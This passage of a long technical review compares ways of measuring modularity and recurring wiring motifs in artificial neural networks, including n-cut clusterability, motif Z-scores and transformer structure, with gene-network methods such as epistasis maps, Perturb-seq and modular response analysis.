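The results for convolutional networks are less consistent. After pruning, small networks trained on digits were less clusterable than their shuffled copies (10.46 against 10.03 without dropout or penalties). A larger network for colour photographs, from the VGG family, was clearly more clusterable than its shuffled copies when trained with both dropout and pruning (6.34 against 7.98), but less clusterable than them without dropout (8.13 against 3.60).

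The team also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. ResNet-50 scored 4.125, while its shuffled copies averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of only 0.001. This gap is highly significant, at 60 standard deviations, but small, at 1.4 per cent of the score. VGG-16 had a larger gap, scoring 7.80 against an average of 8.21 for its shuffled copies.

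The absolute scores in this group mostly reflect the networks' architecture. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, which the team attributes to the separate branches built into it. Depth probably matters too, because a deeper network has more layers to divide into consecutive blocks. The n-cut fell from 7.90 for the 18-layer ResNet to 6.32 with 34 layers and 4.13 with 50.

Other researchers, citing Filan, have since reported that the team found no more modularity than expected by chance when it reran its experiments with a different measure. This account is second-hand, and the researchers don't name the measure or give any numbers. If it is right, the main finding may depend on the choice of n-cut as the measure.

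### Problems with the graph

A score for the graph is useful only if the graph represents how the network works, and one simple change shows that it may not. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a chain of four units, $x \to h_1 \to h_2 \to y$, with a weight of 1 on each connection, the best split into two groups cuts the middle connection and has an n-cut of 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.667.

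Now multiply the weight into $h_1$ by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10. Before the change, an input of 3 gave $h_1$ an activation of 3, and $h_2$ received 3 × 1 = 3. Now $h_1$ has an activation of 30, and $h_2$ receives 30 × 0.1 = 3. The output is the same for every input. But the connections now have strengths of 10, 0.1 and 1, and the same split scores

$$\frac{0.1}{20.1}+\frac{0.1}{2.1}=0.053$$

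Rescaling the weights reduces the n-cut by a factor of more than twelve without changing what the network computes. Comparing the network with shuffled copies does not solve this problem, because the copies contain the same rescaled weights in different places.

Ordinary training probably distorts the scores much less than this, since the units of a layer start at similar scales and separating them wouldn't lower the loss. But if researchers add a penalty that rewards a low n-cut, training can lower the n-cut by rescaling units, without changing what the network computes. In such experiments, Filan and his colleagues therefore normalised the weights after every training step. They rescaled each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias so that the squares summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. Both versions of the chain then have weights of 1.41, 1.41 and 0.5, and both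 score 0.92.

Normalisation therefore gives the same score to networks that differ only in the scales of their units. But the score still depends on a convention, because the last layer has no fixed scale and has to absorb all the adjustments. If the squares had to sum to 1, both chains would have three weights of 1 and score 0.667. The team describes normalisation only for networks trained to be clusterable, so the scores in the table depend on whatever scales ordinary training produced.

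Normalisation does not account for the signs of the weights. Suppose two units in one group always have the same activation and feed a unit in another group through weights of +5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, so no signal crosses between the groups, but the graph still has edges between them with a total strength of 10.

The graph also takes no account of the data. In the standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the weights from them have no effect on the network's output for those images, but they still count as edges unless pruning removes them. A small weight can also matter a lot if the activation of the unit it comes from varies widely. A graph built from correlations between activations avoids both problems and doesn't change when a unit is rescaled. But its edges, like those of a gene co-expression network, show only correlation.

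Edge strengths can even make modules harder to find. In *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025) analysed how distinct two equal groups in an artificial network must be for a spectral method to detect them. When the strengths were unrelated to the groups and followed an exponential distribution, the threshold was $\sqrt{2}$ times as high as with equal strengths. In a heavily pruned neural network, it would therefore make sense to cluster the pattern of surviving connections separately, ignoring their strengths.

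### Transformers

All of these networks predate the wide use of transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers are harder to turn into a graph. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it, so a unit in the second layer can directly affect one in the twentieth. A graph that joins only neighbouring layers would leave out these direct links. A graph with a node for each position in the list would include them, but these nodes would link all the layers, much as water and ATP link distant parts of metabolism.

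Attention layers, which move information between tokens, cause another difficulty. The network computes how strongly one token influences another separately for each text, so no fixed weight gives the strength of that connection. Filan (2024) writes in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that it is not obvious how to turn an attention layer into a weighted graph, or how to represent layers that apply the same weights to every token. He also doubts that single neurons are the right nodes. One alternative is to use directions in a layer's activity, which may combine many neurons.

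*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) avoids most of these problems by studying one part of the transformer at a time. Between its attention layers, a transformer has small MLPs that process each token separately. Zhang took a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens, and made a separate graph of each of its twelve MLPs. Each graph has 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs. This method leaves out attention and cannot find modules that span several transformer layers.

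With 12 groups, the n-cuts of the unpruned MLPs were on average 0.27 lower than those of their shuffled copies. The shuffled scores varied by only about 0.002, so the gap reflects real structure, but it means that the share of a group's connection strength leading outside the group is only about 2 percentage points lower. The gap was 0.45 in each of the first three MLPs and between 0.10 and 0.21 in the last five. After Zhang pruned 70 per cent of the weights and retrained the network, the average gap rose to 0.54. At 90 per cent it reached 1.03, but the network's accuracy had fallen from 84 to about 62 per cent.

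Some of that rise may come from fragments, small groups of units that have lost all their outside connections. A fragment adds nothing to the n-cut, whereas an ordinary group adds almost 1. In the pruned networks, about 40 per cent of the clusters contained fewer than 1 per cent of an MLP's nodes, twice the proportion in the unpruned network. Zhang also ran a stricter comparison, which kept any fragments in place by shuffling the surviving weights only among the surviving connections. The gaps were then 0.33 at 70 per cent pruning and 0.48 at 90 per cent. The arrangement of the surviving weights therefore adds some structure, but much of the larger gap came from which connections pruning had removed.

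A similar rescaling problem arises here. A transformer typically multiplies each of an MLP's inputs by a learned gain and adds an offset before applying the weights. Doubling one input's gain and offset while halving the weights applied to that input would change Zhang's graph but not the network's output.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that positive modularity appears during training in the weights of BDH-GPU, a language model built as an alternative to the transformer. A positive score alone is weak evidence of clustering, because random graphs have one too. After discarding weaker connections, the researchers also found a core-periphery structure, in which a densely connected centre has sparser surroundings. A network can have this structure without dividing into separate modules.

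The evidence for the residual stream itself comes from activity. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) treats each position in the stream as a node and links positions whose values rise and fall together, or move in opposite directions, over 1,000 text samples. It keeps the 20 strongest links for each position and searches for communities at 64 points in a 32-layer model. It finds between 6 and 87 communities per layer in every model studied. The method can therefore divide the stream at every depth, but without a randomised comparison we cannot tell how much of the division exceeds chance.

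## What do network motifs reveal, and can they be counted in a neural network?

A network without clear modules may still consist of small patterns that recur, much as different electronic circuits reuse the same few combinations of components. Biologists look for these by counting patterns of three or four nodes. A network motif is a pattern that occurs more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. Motifs can overlap, unlike the groups in a partition, so one gene may belong to many of them.

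### Counting patterns against chance

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, set out the method for networks whose edges have a direction. There are 13 ways to connect three nodes with arrows and 199 ways to connect four. A program goes through every connected set of three or four nodes and counts how often each pattern occurs. It then repeats the count in (usually) 1,000 randomised networks, in which each node keeps its number of incoming arrows and its number of outgoing arrows. The score for a pattern is

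$$Z=\frac{N_{\text{real}}-\langle N_{\text{rand}}\rangle}{\sigma_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $N_{\text{real}}$ is the count in the real network, and $\langle N_{\text{rand}}\rangle$ and $\sigma_{\text{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in the randomised ones. A pattern qualifies as a motif if a randomised network has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing it as often as the real one does. It must also occur at least four times with completely different nodes. For four-node patterns, the randomised networks also have to match the real one's count of every three-node pattern. Otherwise a four-node pattern might score highly only because it contains a common three-node one.

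The best-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X regulates gene Y, and both regulate gene Z. The *E. coli* network that Milo and colleagues used has 424 nodes and 519 arrows, and it contains 40 of these loops. The randomised versions contain 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so

$$Z=\frac{40-7}{3}=11$$

(The published score is 10, because the paper rounds the mean and standard deviation for print.) If the 519 arrows joined nodes at random, we would expect only about 1.8 loops, the cube of the average number of arrows per node. Keeping each node's degree raises the expected number to 7, because a few regulators control very many genes and such hubs form loops easily. The nodes' degrees don't explain the other 33 loops.

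The feed-forward loop was the only three-node motif in both *E. coli* and yeast. Yeast has 70 of these loops, compared with 11 expected by chance. The bi-fan, in which two regulators control the same two genes, was also a motif in both networks. Adding, removing or rearranging 20 per cent of the arrows at random left the list of motifs unchanged, so the results did not depend on a perfect map.

A pattern can have a high Z without being much more common than expected by chance. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the feed-forward loop has a Z of 3.7 but occurs 125 times against an expected 90, an excess of 39 per cent. Z also tends to be higher in larger networks. The same loop has a Z of 285 in an electronic chip with 10,383 components. Comparing raw Z-scores between networks of different sizes is therefore as misleading as comparing raw values of Q.

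### How the loop ignores brief signals

In one kind of feed-forward loop, all three arrows are activating, and Z switches on only when there is enough of both X and Y. The genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose are controlled this way, with the proteins Crp and AraC as X and Y.

When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y. If it makes Y at a constant rate and loses a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of it per unit of time, the level of Y as a share of its maximum is

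$$y(t)=1-e^{-\alpha t}$$

If Z needs Y to reach a share $\theta$, it switches on after a delay of

$$t_{\text{delay}}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{1-\theta}$$

With $\alpha$ equal to 1 per hour and a threshold of one half, the delay is 42 minutes. A 30-minute signal brings Y to only 39 per cent of its maximum, so Z never switches on. A signal longer than 42 minutes switches Z on, and when that signal ends, Z switches off at once because it needs both X and Y. The loop therefore filters out brief signals without slowing the response to the end of a long one.

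Milo and colleagues suggest that the loop might serve the same function in nervous systems. Many of the neurons in the X position in *C. elegans* are sensory neurons, which have to work in noisy surroundings.

### Does a motif show that selection favoured it?

A high Z shows only that the randomisation left out whatever produced the extra feed-forward loops, which may not have been evolutionary selection for their function. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) demonstrated this by placing 900 nodes on a square grid and joining pairs at random, with a probability that fell with distance. No rule favoured any pattern, yet the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and a third motif from *C. elegans* were all over-represented compared with 2,000 randomised versions of the network. Neighbouring neurons in the worm also connect more often than distant ones, and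 the standard randomisation removes this tendency.

The same team grew networks by adding nodes one at a time, each more likely to attach to nodes that already had many connections. Neither of the team's procedures for assigning directions to the connections selected for or against feed-forward loops, yet the loops were always significantly over-represented when arrows ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly under-represented when arrows pointed in random directions.

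Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science*. Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, examined the distance explanation in detail in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They accept that distance alone can create motifs, but show that it creates them in fixed proportions. Three neighbouring nodes with one arrow between each pair can be connected in eight ways, because each arrow can point either way. In two of these the arrows form a circle (a feedback loop), and the other six are feed-forward loops. If only distance matters, there should be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop, but *C. elegans* has 22 for every one.

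This mismatch rules out only the simplest version of the distance explanation. If signals mostly flow one way, say from sensory neurons to motor neurons, feedback loops will be rare however useful they are. Itzkovitz and Alon therefore added a preferred direction to their model and also compared four-node patterns. For one pair of patterns, the model predicts the ratio of their counts to be 2 with no preferred direction and 0.8 when all arrows point the same way. Among the worm's strong connections, the ratio is 0.08. Distance and direction together don't reproduce the worm's wiring, although some other process without selection might.

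The choice of null model remains open. In *Discovering Motifs to Fingerprint Multi-Layer Networks*, Sharma, Renz and Hövel (2024) compared the worm's nervous system with 1,000 degree-preserving randomisations, which they note are one of many options. The causes of motifs in bacteria also remain open. In *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, Camas and Poyatos (2008) found that a regulator's tendency to form feed-forward loops depends on how many genes it controls.

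Simulations can at least show whether selection is able to produce a motif. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse (2026), in *How Is Gene-Regulatory Evolution Affected by Cell-to-Cell Variability?*, evolved gene networks towards a fixed pattern of activity while randomly varying the strength of each interaction. Every gene regulated every other, so selection could change the signs and strengths of interactions but not the number of feed-forward loops. They counted how many loops were coherent, meaning that X has the same effect on Z directly as it has through Y. Coherent loops became more common than in networks that had not evolved or had evolved without noise. This shows that selection for reliability can favour a motif, though not that it did so in *E. coli*. It also shows that counting signs can reveal structure that counting connections would miss.

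### One pattern can do several jobs

Even if selection did favour a wiring pattern, we could not tell why from the pattern alone, because the same arrows between X, Y and Z can produce different behaviour. If Z needs either X or Y instead of both, it switches on as soon as X does and stays on after X stops until Y has decayed. The loop then ignores brief interruptions in a signal instead of brief signals. If Y represses Z, the loop can produce a pulse, because Z rises when X appears and falls once Y has built up.

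In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram and colleagues (2006) simulated the bi-fan motif. In one test, they gave two versions of the motif the same input, an hour of activation through one regulator and then an hour through the other. The two responses had very different peaks. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2015) simulated nearly 17 million three-gene circuits and recorded the patterns of gene activity that each could produce. A single wiring diagram could support between 12 and almost 30,000 different patterns, depending on how each gene combined its inputs. Most patterns could also arise from more than one wiring diagram.

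These results limit what biologists can learn from a motif count, because they often do not know the strength of an interaction or the rule by which a gene combines its inputs. This problem is less serious in a neural network, where researchers can work out from the weights what any particular three-unit pattern computes, but they have difficulty counting the patterns.

### Architecture fixes much of the count

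A strictly layered network cannot contain a feed-forward loop, because if X feeds Y and Y feeds Z, then Z lies two layers after X, and no connection runs directly from X to Z. Only three of the 13 three-node patterns can occur: a chain, one unit feeding two others, and two units feeding a third. If the network is fully connected, the layer widths determine how many of each it has, so the digit reader described earlier has 784 × 256 × 10 = 2,007,040 chains both before and after training.

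Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers. If we gave the digit reader a direct connection from every input to every output, each of its two million chains would become a feed-forward loop. The loop count would rise from zero to two million because of this design decision, with no change in what the network had learned. The residual stream of a transformer has a similar effect.

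Training can affect the count only if researchers discard some connections before counting. Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a small layered network of 31 inputs, two middle layers of 20 and 10 units, and four outputs. They trained it to sort artificial examples into four classes. In one dataset, each example recorded a path down a branching tree, so its features had a hierarchy. In the other, the features formed four separate groups, and each class used one of them. They started from three kinds of random weights: small values from a bell curve ("normal"), values scaled to the size of each layer ("Glorot"), and weight tables whose rows or columns are at right angles ("orthogonal").

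They turned weights into edges by fitting a bell curve to all the weights and deleting those where the curve was at least 55 per cent of its peak height, which means every weight within 1.09 standard deviations of the average. If the weights followed the curve exactly, this would delete about 73 per cent of them. They then labelled each remaining connection as strongly positive, strongly negative or mild, and used a standard program to count patterns of four and six units. They describe the 55 per cent threshold as a free parameter, which they chose partly to keep the computing time manageable.

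The same two four-unit patterns had the highest Z-scores however the weights were initialized. Both are also common in the networks of proteins that relay signals inside cells, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of network may process information similarly. But with Glorot and orthogonal initialization, these patterns already stood out before training. Initial weights drawn from a normal distribution gave a flatter Z-score profile, which the team attributes to their smaller values. The threshold is more likely to delete small weights, so the flat profile may partly reflect how the graph was made.

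Networks with Glorot or orthogonal weights also learned faster, and Zambra and colleagues propose that the motifs present at the start helped them. Larger initial weights could explain both observations even if the motifs played no role. The six-unit patterns differed between the two datasets and between the initialisations, but they could not tell whether this came from the data or from randomness in training. Repeating each run from many random starting points would help separate these two causes.

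They also warn that the layered design itself may produce the four-unit motifs, and a rough calculation supports this. If we keep each of the 860 connections in an untrained version of their network with a probability of 27 per cent, it will contain about 516 bi-fans on average. If we then swap arrows in the usual way, without regard to layers, some will run from inputs straight to outputs or between units of the same layer, and the expected number of bi-fans falls to roughly 240. A network with no learned structure would therefore appear to have a strong motif. Swapping arrows only between the same two layers would avoid this, but it requires a pruned network, because a fully connected one already has every possible connection and leaves nothing to swap.

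Untrained networks provide a second baseline. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) looked for groups of units that influence one another jointly, by suppressing several units together and recording which others changed. The networks had two inputs, and their task was to identify which quarter of the plane a point lay in. Trained networks had up to 365 such groups, while networks that Bleher designed by hand for the same task had at most 23. Untrained networks with random weights had numbers similar to the trained ones, so learning does not appear to explain the difference. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve counts from untrained networks were higher than the trained network's count for the same quarter.

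### Which patterns help a recurrent network?

Recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops, allow all 13 connected patterns. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) counted the patterns in such networks and tested whether the counts predict what a network can learn. Unlike Milo and colleagues, they did not compare the counts with chance.

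There are 4,096 ways to wire four neurons if no neuron connects to itself. Talpir and Schneidman tried to train each of these networks on all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The inputs set the neurons' initial states, the network ran for three steps, and a separate neuron read out the answer. They made ten attempts to train each network on each function, starting from different random weights. They scored each network by the share of functions it learned to compute without error. Most networks learned few functions perfectly, but some learned nearly all.

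The number of connections predicted the score poorly. Some sparse networks did better than denser ones, usually because they contained short cycles, where a signal returns to its starting point after two or three connections. Networks with such cycles were also often the sparsest ones able to compute a particular function. Talpir and Schneidman then trained a small neural network to predict the scores from the counts of all 16 three-neuron patterns (the 13 connected ones and three with at least one isolated neuron). They trained it on half the networks, and it was almost perfectly accurate on the other half.

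This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The 4,096 networks contain only 218 distinct wirings, because many are the same network with the neurons renumbered. A random split puts copies of most wirings in both the training and test halves, so the predictor could do well by memorising them. A simpler predictor gives better evidence for a general rule. It used only the numbers of connections, two-neuron cycles and three-neuron cycles, and achieved most of the accuracy of the full set of counts.

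The tests on larger networks are more convincing, because Talpir and Schneidman changed the wiring and observed the effect. These networks had ten input neurons and up to 90 others, and learned random functions of ten inputs. Networks without cycles did much worse than randomly wired ones of the same size and density. Signals might simply have reached fewer neurons, so Talpir and Schneidman also built networks where signals spread widely but there were no three-neuron cycles. These did poorly too. Adding extra three-neuron cycles to random networks improved their accuracy, except in the largest and densest ones, which already had many.

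Short cycles therefore increase what these networks can compute, perhaps because they let information persist from one step to the next. The networks ran for only three steps, just long enough for a signal to go once round a three-neuron cycle, so longer runs might favour longer cycles. The researchers also fixed each wiring diagram before training, so the counts describe the architecture, not what the network learned. The result does not directly apply to layered networks or to a single pass through a transformer, since neither contains cycles.

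### Motifs in circuit analysis

Interpretability researchers also use "motif" for a kind of computation that recurs in several circuits, where a circuit is the part of a network sufficient for one behaviour. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues took the term from systems biology and gave examples from an image classifier. In one, a set of units detects dogs' heads facing left, another set detects heads facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Units in a later layer combine them and respond to a head facing either way. The researchers call this "union over cases", and found it by studying which images activate each unit and which weights connect the units.

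The computation is distinctive because of what the two units in its last step detect, so counting wiring patterns would not have found it. The wiring of that step is just two units feeding a third, a pattern that occurs more than 78 million times between the inputs and the middle layer of the digit reader.

The same is true of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described in transformers in 2022. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer uses these marks to find earlier occurrences of the current token, and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. Researchers recognise the pair by this behaviour in models of many sizes, although the heads sit in different layers and have different weights. To calculate a Z-score for this kind of motif, researchers would first have to identify the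 computation, then decide how often to expect it by chance.

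## How do gene knockouts reveal modules in a cell?

To find a cell's functional modules, biologists knock out (delete or disable) genes and measure what happens to the cell. A wiring diagram alone cannot show these modules.

### Why one knockout is not enough

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. Under standard laboratory conditions, about 1,000 of them are essential, meaning the cell dies without them. Most of the others seem to matter little on their own.

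Knowing whether a cell survives the loss of one gene is not much help in finding modules. A gene may look dispensable because another gene does the same work. A typical human cell makes over 200 kinds of solute carrier, proteins that move molecules across membranes. Wolf, Leippe and colleagues (2025) explain in *The genetic interaction map of the human solute carrier superfamily* that these carriers overlap in what they transport, so removing one may change nothing. Removing an essential gene kills the cell, but the death does not show which job the gene did. A yeast cell dies if it cannot copy its DNA, and it also dies if it cannot make proteins.

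Removing two genes at once can reveal genes that back each other up. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) found about 10,000 pairs of yeast genes where the cell survives losing either gene but not both. About 3,300 genes that yeast can normally live without were essential in cells with a second mutation.

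### Epistasis and interaction profiles

To compare pairs, geneticists first measure each mutant's fitness $f$, its growth as a fraction of a normal cell's. Epistasis, or genetic interaction, is the difference between the double mutant's fitness and the product of the two single mutants' fitnesses:

$$\varepsilon = f_{ab}-f_a f_b$$

If two genes act independently, growth after losing both, as a fraction of normal, should be the product of the fractions after losing each one alone. For example, if losing one gene leaves growth at 90 per cent of normal and losing the other leaves it at 80 per cent, losing both should leave it at 72 per cent.

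Suppose a cell has two pathways that make the same vital substance. Genes A1 and A2 run the two steps of pathway A, and B1 and B2 run those of pathway B. The cell has a fitness of 0.9 without pathway A, 0.8 without pathway B, and 0 without both. Deleting A1 and B1 gives

$$\varepsilon = 0-0.9\times0.8=-0.72$$

This is negative epistasis, where the double mutant does worse than predicted. Deleting A1 and A2 gives

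$$\varepsilon = 0.9-0.9\times0.9=+0.09$$

This is positive epistasis. The first deletion had already stopped pathway A, so the second did no further damage. The full table is:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | +0.09 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| A2 | +0.09 | – | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| B1 | −0.72 | −0.72 | – | +0.16 |
| B2 | −0.72 | −0.72 | +0.16 | – |

Each row is a gene's interaction profile. A1 and A2 have the same values in the columns for B1 and B2, and vice versa. Grouping genes with similar profiles therefore recovers the two pathways. Grouping the genes that interact most strongly would not, because the strongest interactions are between the pathways. In this respect the method is closer to a block model than to a search for high Q.

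All the interactions between the two pathways also have the same sign. Geneticists call this pattern monochromatic and can use it as a second way to find modules.

Both methods depend on the rule used to predict the fitness of a double mutant when the two genes are independent. If two single mutants each have a fitness of 0.5, the product rule predicts 0.25 for the double mutant, while a rule that adds the two losses predicts 0. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.2 would therefore show negative epistasis under the first rule and positive epistasis under the second. In yeast, fewer than 5 per cent of double mutants depart from the product rule, according to *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum*.

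### Simulated yeast

In *Modular epistasis in yeast metabolism* (2005), Daniel Segrè and colleagues looked for monochromatic modules in a computer model of yeast. Their method, flux balance analysis, starts from a list of the reactions a cell can carry out. It then finds the reaction rates that give the fastest growth, subject to the constraint that the cell makes each substance as fast as it uses it up. To delete a gene, the team set the rates of the reactions that depend on it to zero. They deleted 890 metabolic genes, singly and in every possible pair (about 396,000 pairs). They could then sort the genes into groups with related functions so that the interactions between any two groups mostly had the same sign.

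The simulation assumes that the list of reactions is complete and that a mutant cell adjusts its metabolism to grow as fast as it can. These are strong assumptions, and *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding* reports that the method fails to predict two thirds of the epistasis that experiments find in yeast. The paper also describes later simulations by Snitkin and colleagues, who measured the rates of individual reactions instead of growth. In those simulations, the same two genes could interact positively for one reaction and negatively for another. A monochromatic pattern may therefore depend on measuring growth.

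### Living yeast

Costanzo, Wallace and colleagues (2010) tested 5.4 million gene pairs in living yeast and obtained profiles for about three quarters of its genes. The 2016 map covers about 23 million double mutants and 90 per cent of the genes. The team made it with an automated system that crosses strains with different mutations. Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, so for 868 of these genes they used mutations that make the protein sensitive to heat, and grew the cells at a temperature where it still partly worked. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions.

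Costanzo and colleagues then used the correlations between profiles to cluster 936 mutants with at least one close match each. At correlations above 0.4, the clusters corresponded to pathways or protein complexes (groups of proteins that work together as a unit). At lower correlations, these clusters merged into larger ones that corresponded first to broader processes, such as DNA repair, and then to compartments of the cell, such as the nucleus. This hierarchy came entirely from measurements of growth, unlike the one Ravasz and colleagues found in metabolism.

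The team first checked the groups against Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions. In the network of similar profiles, 17 regions contained more genes with related functions than expected by chance. These regions covered 1,343 genes, about a quarter of those tested.

Their experiments on unfamiliar genes are better evidence. The profile of one essential gene, which they named *IPA1*, resembled those of genes that help cut and finish the ends of RNA messages. Its protein binds two members of the complex that does this, and mutants often cut their messages in the wrong place. Six other little-known genes had similar profiles and strong negative interactions with genes for making certain amino acids, which suggested that the six help the cell take in amino acids. Mutants lacking genes from this group did absorb less of the amino acid phenylalanine, and a protein that imports amino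 acids was in the wrong place. The profiles can therefore be used to predict new facts, but the team chose the cases, so we can't infer from them how often such predictions are right.

Some genes interact with genes from many different processes, and these often lie outside the clusters. One example is the gene for Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins keep their shape. Another 1,000 or so genes had too few interactions to place in a cluster, perhaps because they matter only in conditions that the team did not test.

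### Do modules interact with one sign?

The toy cell suggests that interactions within a module should be positive. In the 2016 map, only 20 of 97 complexes composed mainly of nonessential genes had an excess of mostly positive interactions among their members. Five had an excess of mostly negative ones, and the rest had neither. One reason may be that positive epistasis is hard to detect when a complex matters little for growth. If fitness is 0.95 whether a cell loses one member or two, the epistasis is only $0.95-0.95^2=0.0475$, and Costanzo and colleagues counted an interaction only if its size exceeded 0.08.

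Of the 44 complexes encoded mainly by essential genes, 35 had an excess of mostly negative interactions, and none had an excess of mostly positive ones. The heat-sensitive mutations in these genes only weaken the complexes, so a second mutation can do further damage. The sign of the interactions within a module therefore depends partly on whether researchers destroy its parts or only weaken them.

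Two genes can have a positive interaction without working together. The proteasome is a complex that destroys unwanted proteins, including some faulty ones that still partly work. A mutation that weakens the proteasome can save such a protein and improve growth. The team estimated that about 30 per cent of the proteasome's positive interactions arise because one mutation relieves the harm done by another.

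The evidence for monochromatic interactions between modules is also mixed. *Protein Complexes are Central in the Yeast Genetic Landscape* used the 2010 data to test whether the biological processes in Gene Ontology showed this pattern. Only 10 per cent of the processes were monochromatic internally, and less than 1 per cent of the connections between processes were. Protein complexes largely explained the pattern where it occurred. In the 2016 map, 293 of 6,899 pairs of nonessential complexes had an excess of mostly negative interactions between them, and 130 had an excess of mostly positive ones. A shared sign is therefore useful evidence of modules, but a search that requires it everywhere would miss most of the cell's organisation.

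The interactions between two modules can also all have the same sign by chance. If positive and negative interactions are equally common, this happens a quarter of the time when there are three interactions. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *A quantitative analysis of monochromaticity in genetic interaction networks*, noted that the field lacked a suitable measure of how monochromatic a pair of modules is.

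### Maps of human cells

CRISPR gene-editing tools, which use a short "guide" RNA to find a chosen gene, have made these experiments possible in human cells. Maximilian Billmann and colleagues published the largest map in *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* (2026). They combined mutations in 222 genes with mutations in about 17,000 others, testing roughly 4 million pairs and finding about 89,000 interactions. The tested pairs make up about 2.5 per cent of all possible pairs, according to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026).

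The profiles again formed a hierarchy of complexes, processes and compartments. Negative interactions in human cells also appeared between the corresponding yeast genes more often than expected by chance, but positive ones did not. Billmann and colleagues also compared the human gene *PTAR1* with the yeast gene *ECM9*, which yeast cells need to survive. Yeast without *ECM9* survived when the team added *PTAR1* and the human gene for PTAR1's partner protein, so the two species share at least part of this module.

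The map also contains an example of modules that interact with one sign. Two protein complexes, mTORC1 and mTORC2, help control growth. In 17 of the mutant cell lines, further damage to mTORC1 genes had strongly negative effects, while damage to mTORC2 genes had strongly positive ones. Tests of representative lines showed normal mTORC1 activity but badly impaired mTORC2 signalling. These cells depended heavily on mTORC1, and further damage to mTORC2 harmed them less.

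Other teams have mapped smaller sets of genes more completely. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* tested all 149,878 pairs among 548 DNA repair genes. Ordinary CRISPR cuts DNA, which could itself activate the repair system, so the researchers used a version that lowers a gene's activity without cutting. In *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells*, Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) used principles from the yeast maps to choose two modules likely to be rich in interactions, then tested every pair within them in eight cancer cell lines. Using several lines helps because an interaction in one kind of cell may be absent in another. Interactions also depend on the cell's surroundings, and *Large-scale mapping of environmental-genetic interactions* notes that most studies test only one environment.

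### Recording gene activity after each knockout

Growth is a single number, so knockouts with very different effects can look the same. Perturb-seq, introduced in 2016, measures the activity of thousands of genes after each knockout. Researchers give a large population of cells a mixture of CRISPR guides, aiming for one guide per cell. They then sequence RNA from each cell, which shows which guide it received and how active its genes were. For each knockout, they average the cells with the same guide and compare the result with undisturbed cells, producing a profile with thousands of entries. They can group these profiles as they group interaction profiles, without making double knockouts.

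Joseph Replogle and colleagues applied the method in 2022 to nearly all the active genes in a human cell line, lowering each gene's activity and measuring the effects in over 2.5 million cells. One poorly understood gene, *C7orf26*, had a profile like those of the genes for three proteins in a known RNA-processing complex. Biochemical tests confirmed that the protein made from *C7orf26* belongs to the complex and forms a smaller module with those three proteins.

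Perturb-seq detects a gene's function only through its effect on RNA levels, so it may miss a gene whose protein mainly modifies other proteins. Knockouts of unrelated genes can also look alike if they make cells sick enough to trigger the same stress response.

Measurements of gene activity can also show effects that a single growth score does not. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes an experiment on 150 yeast mutants, each lacking one or more of the enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. The most common interaction was "mixed epistasis", in which the same double deletion affected different sets of genes in different ways.

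### Finding direct influences between modules

Profiles can group genes into modules, but they don't show which modules act directly on which others. Modular response analysis, which Boris Kholodenko and colleagues introduced in 2002, estimates these direct influences from small disturbances. The researcher chooses the modules beforehand, and each can be a single protein or a whole pathway, as long as one number can describe its activity.

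The method distinguishes two kinds of response, defined in *Modeling unveils sex differences of signaling networks in mouse embryonic stem cells*. The global response $R_{ij}$ is the total change in module $i$ after module $j$ is disturbed and the whole network has settled. The local response $r_{ij}$ is the direct effect of module $j$ on module $i$ if everything else stays fixed. Researchers can measure the global response, but they want to know the local one.

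With two modules, suppose a drug acts directly on module 2 only. Any change in module 1 must then come from the change in module 2, so $R_{12}=r_{12}R_{22}$. A second drug that acts directly on module 1 only gives the other influence:

$$r_{12}=\frac{R_{12}}{R_{22}},\qquad r_{21}=\frac{R_{21}}{R_{11}}$$

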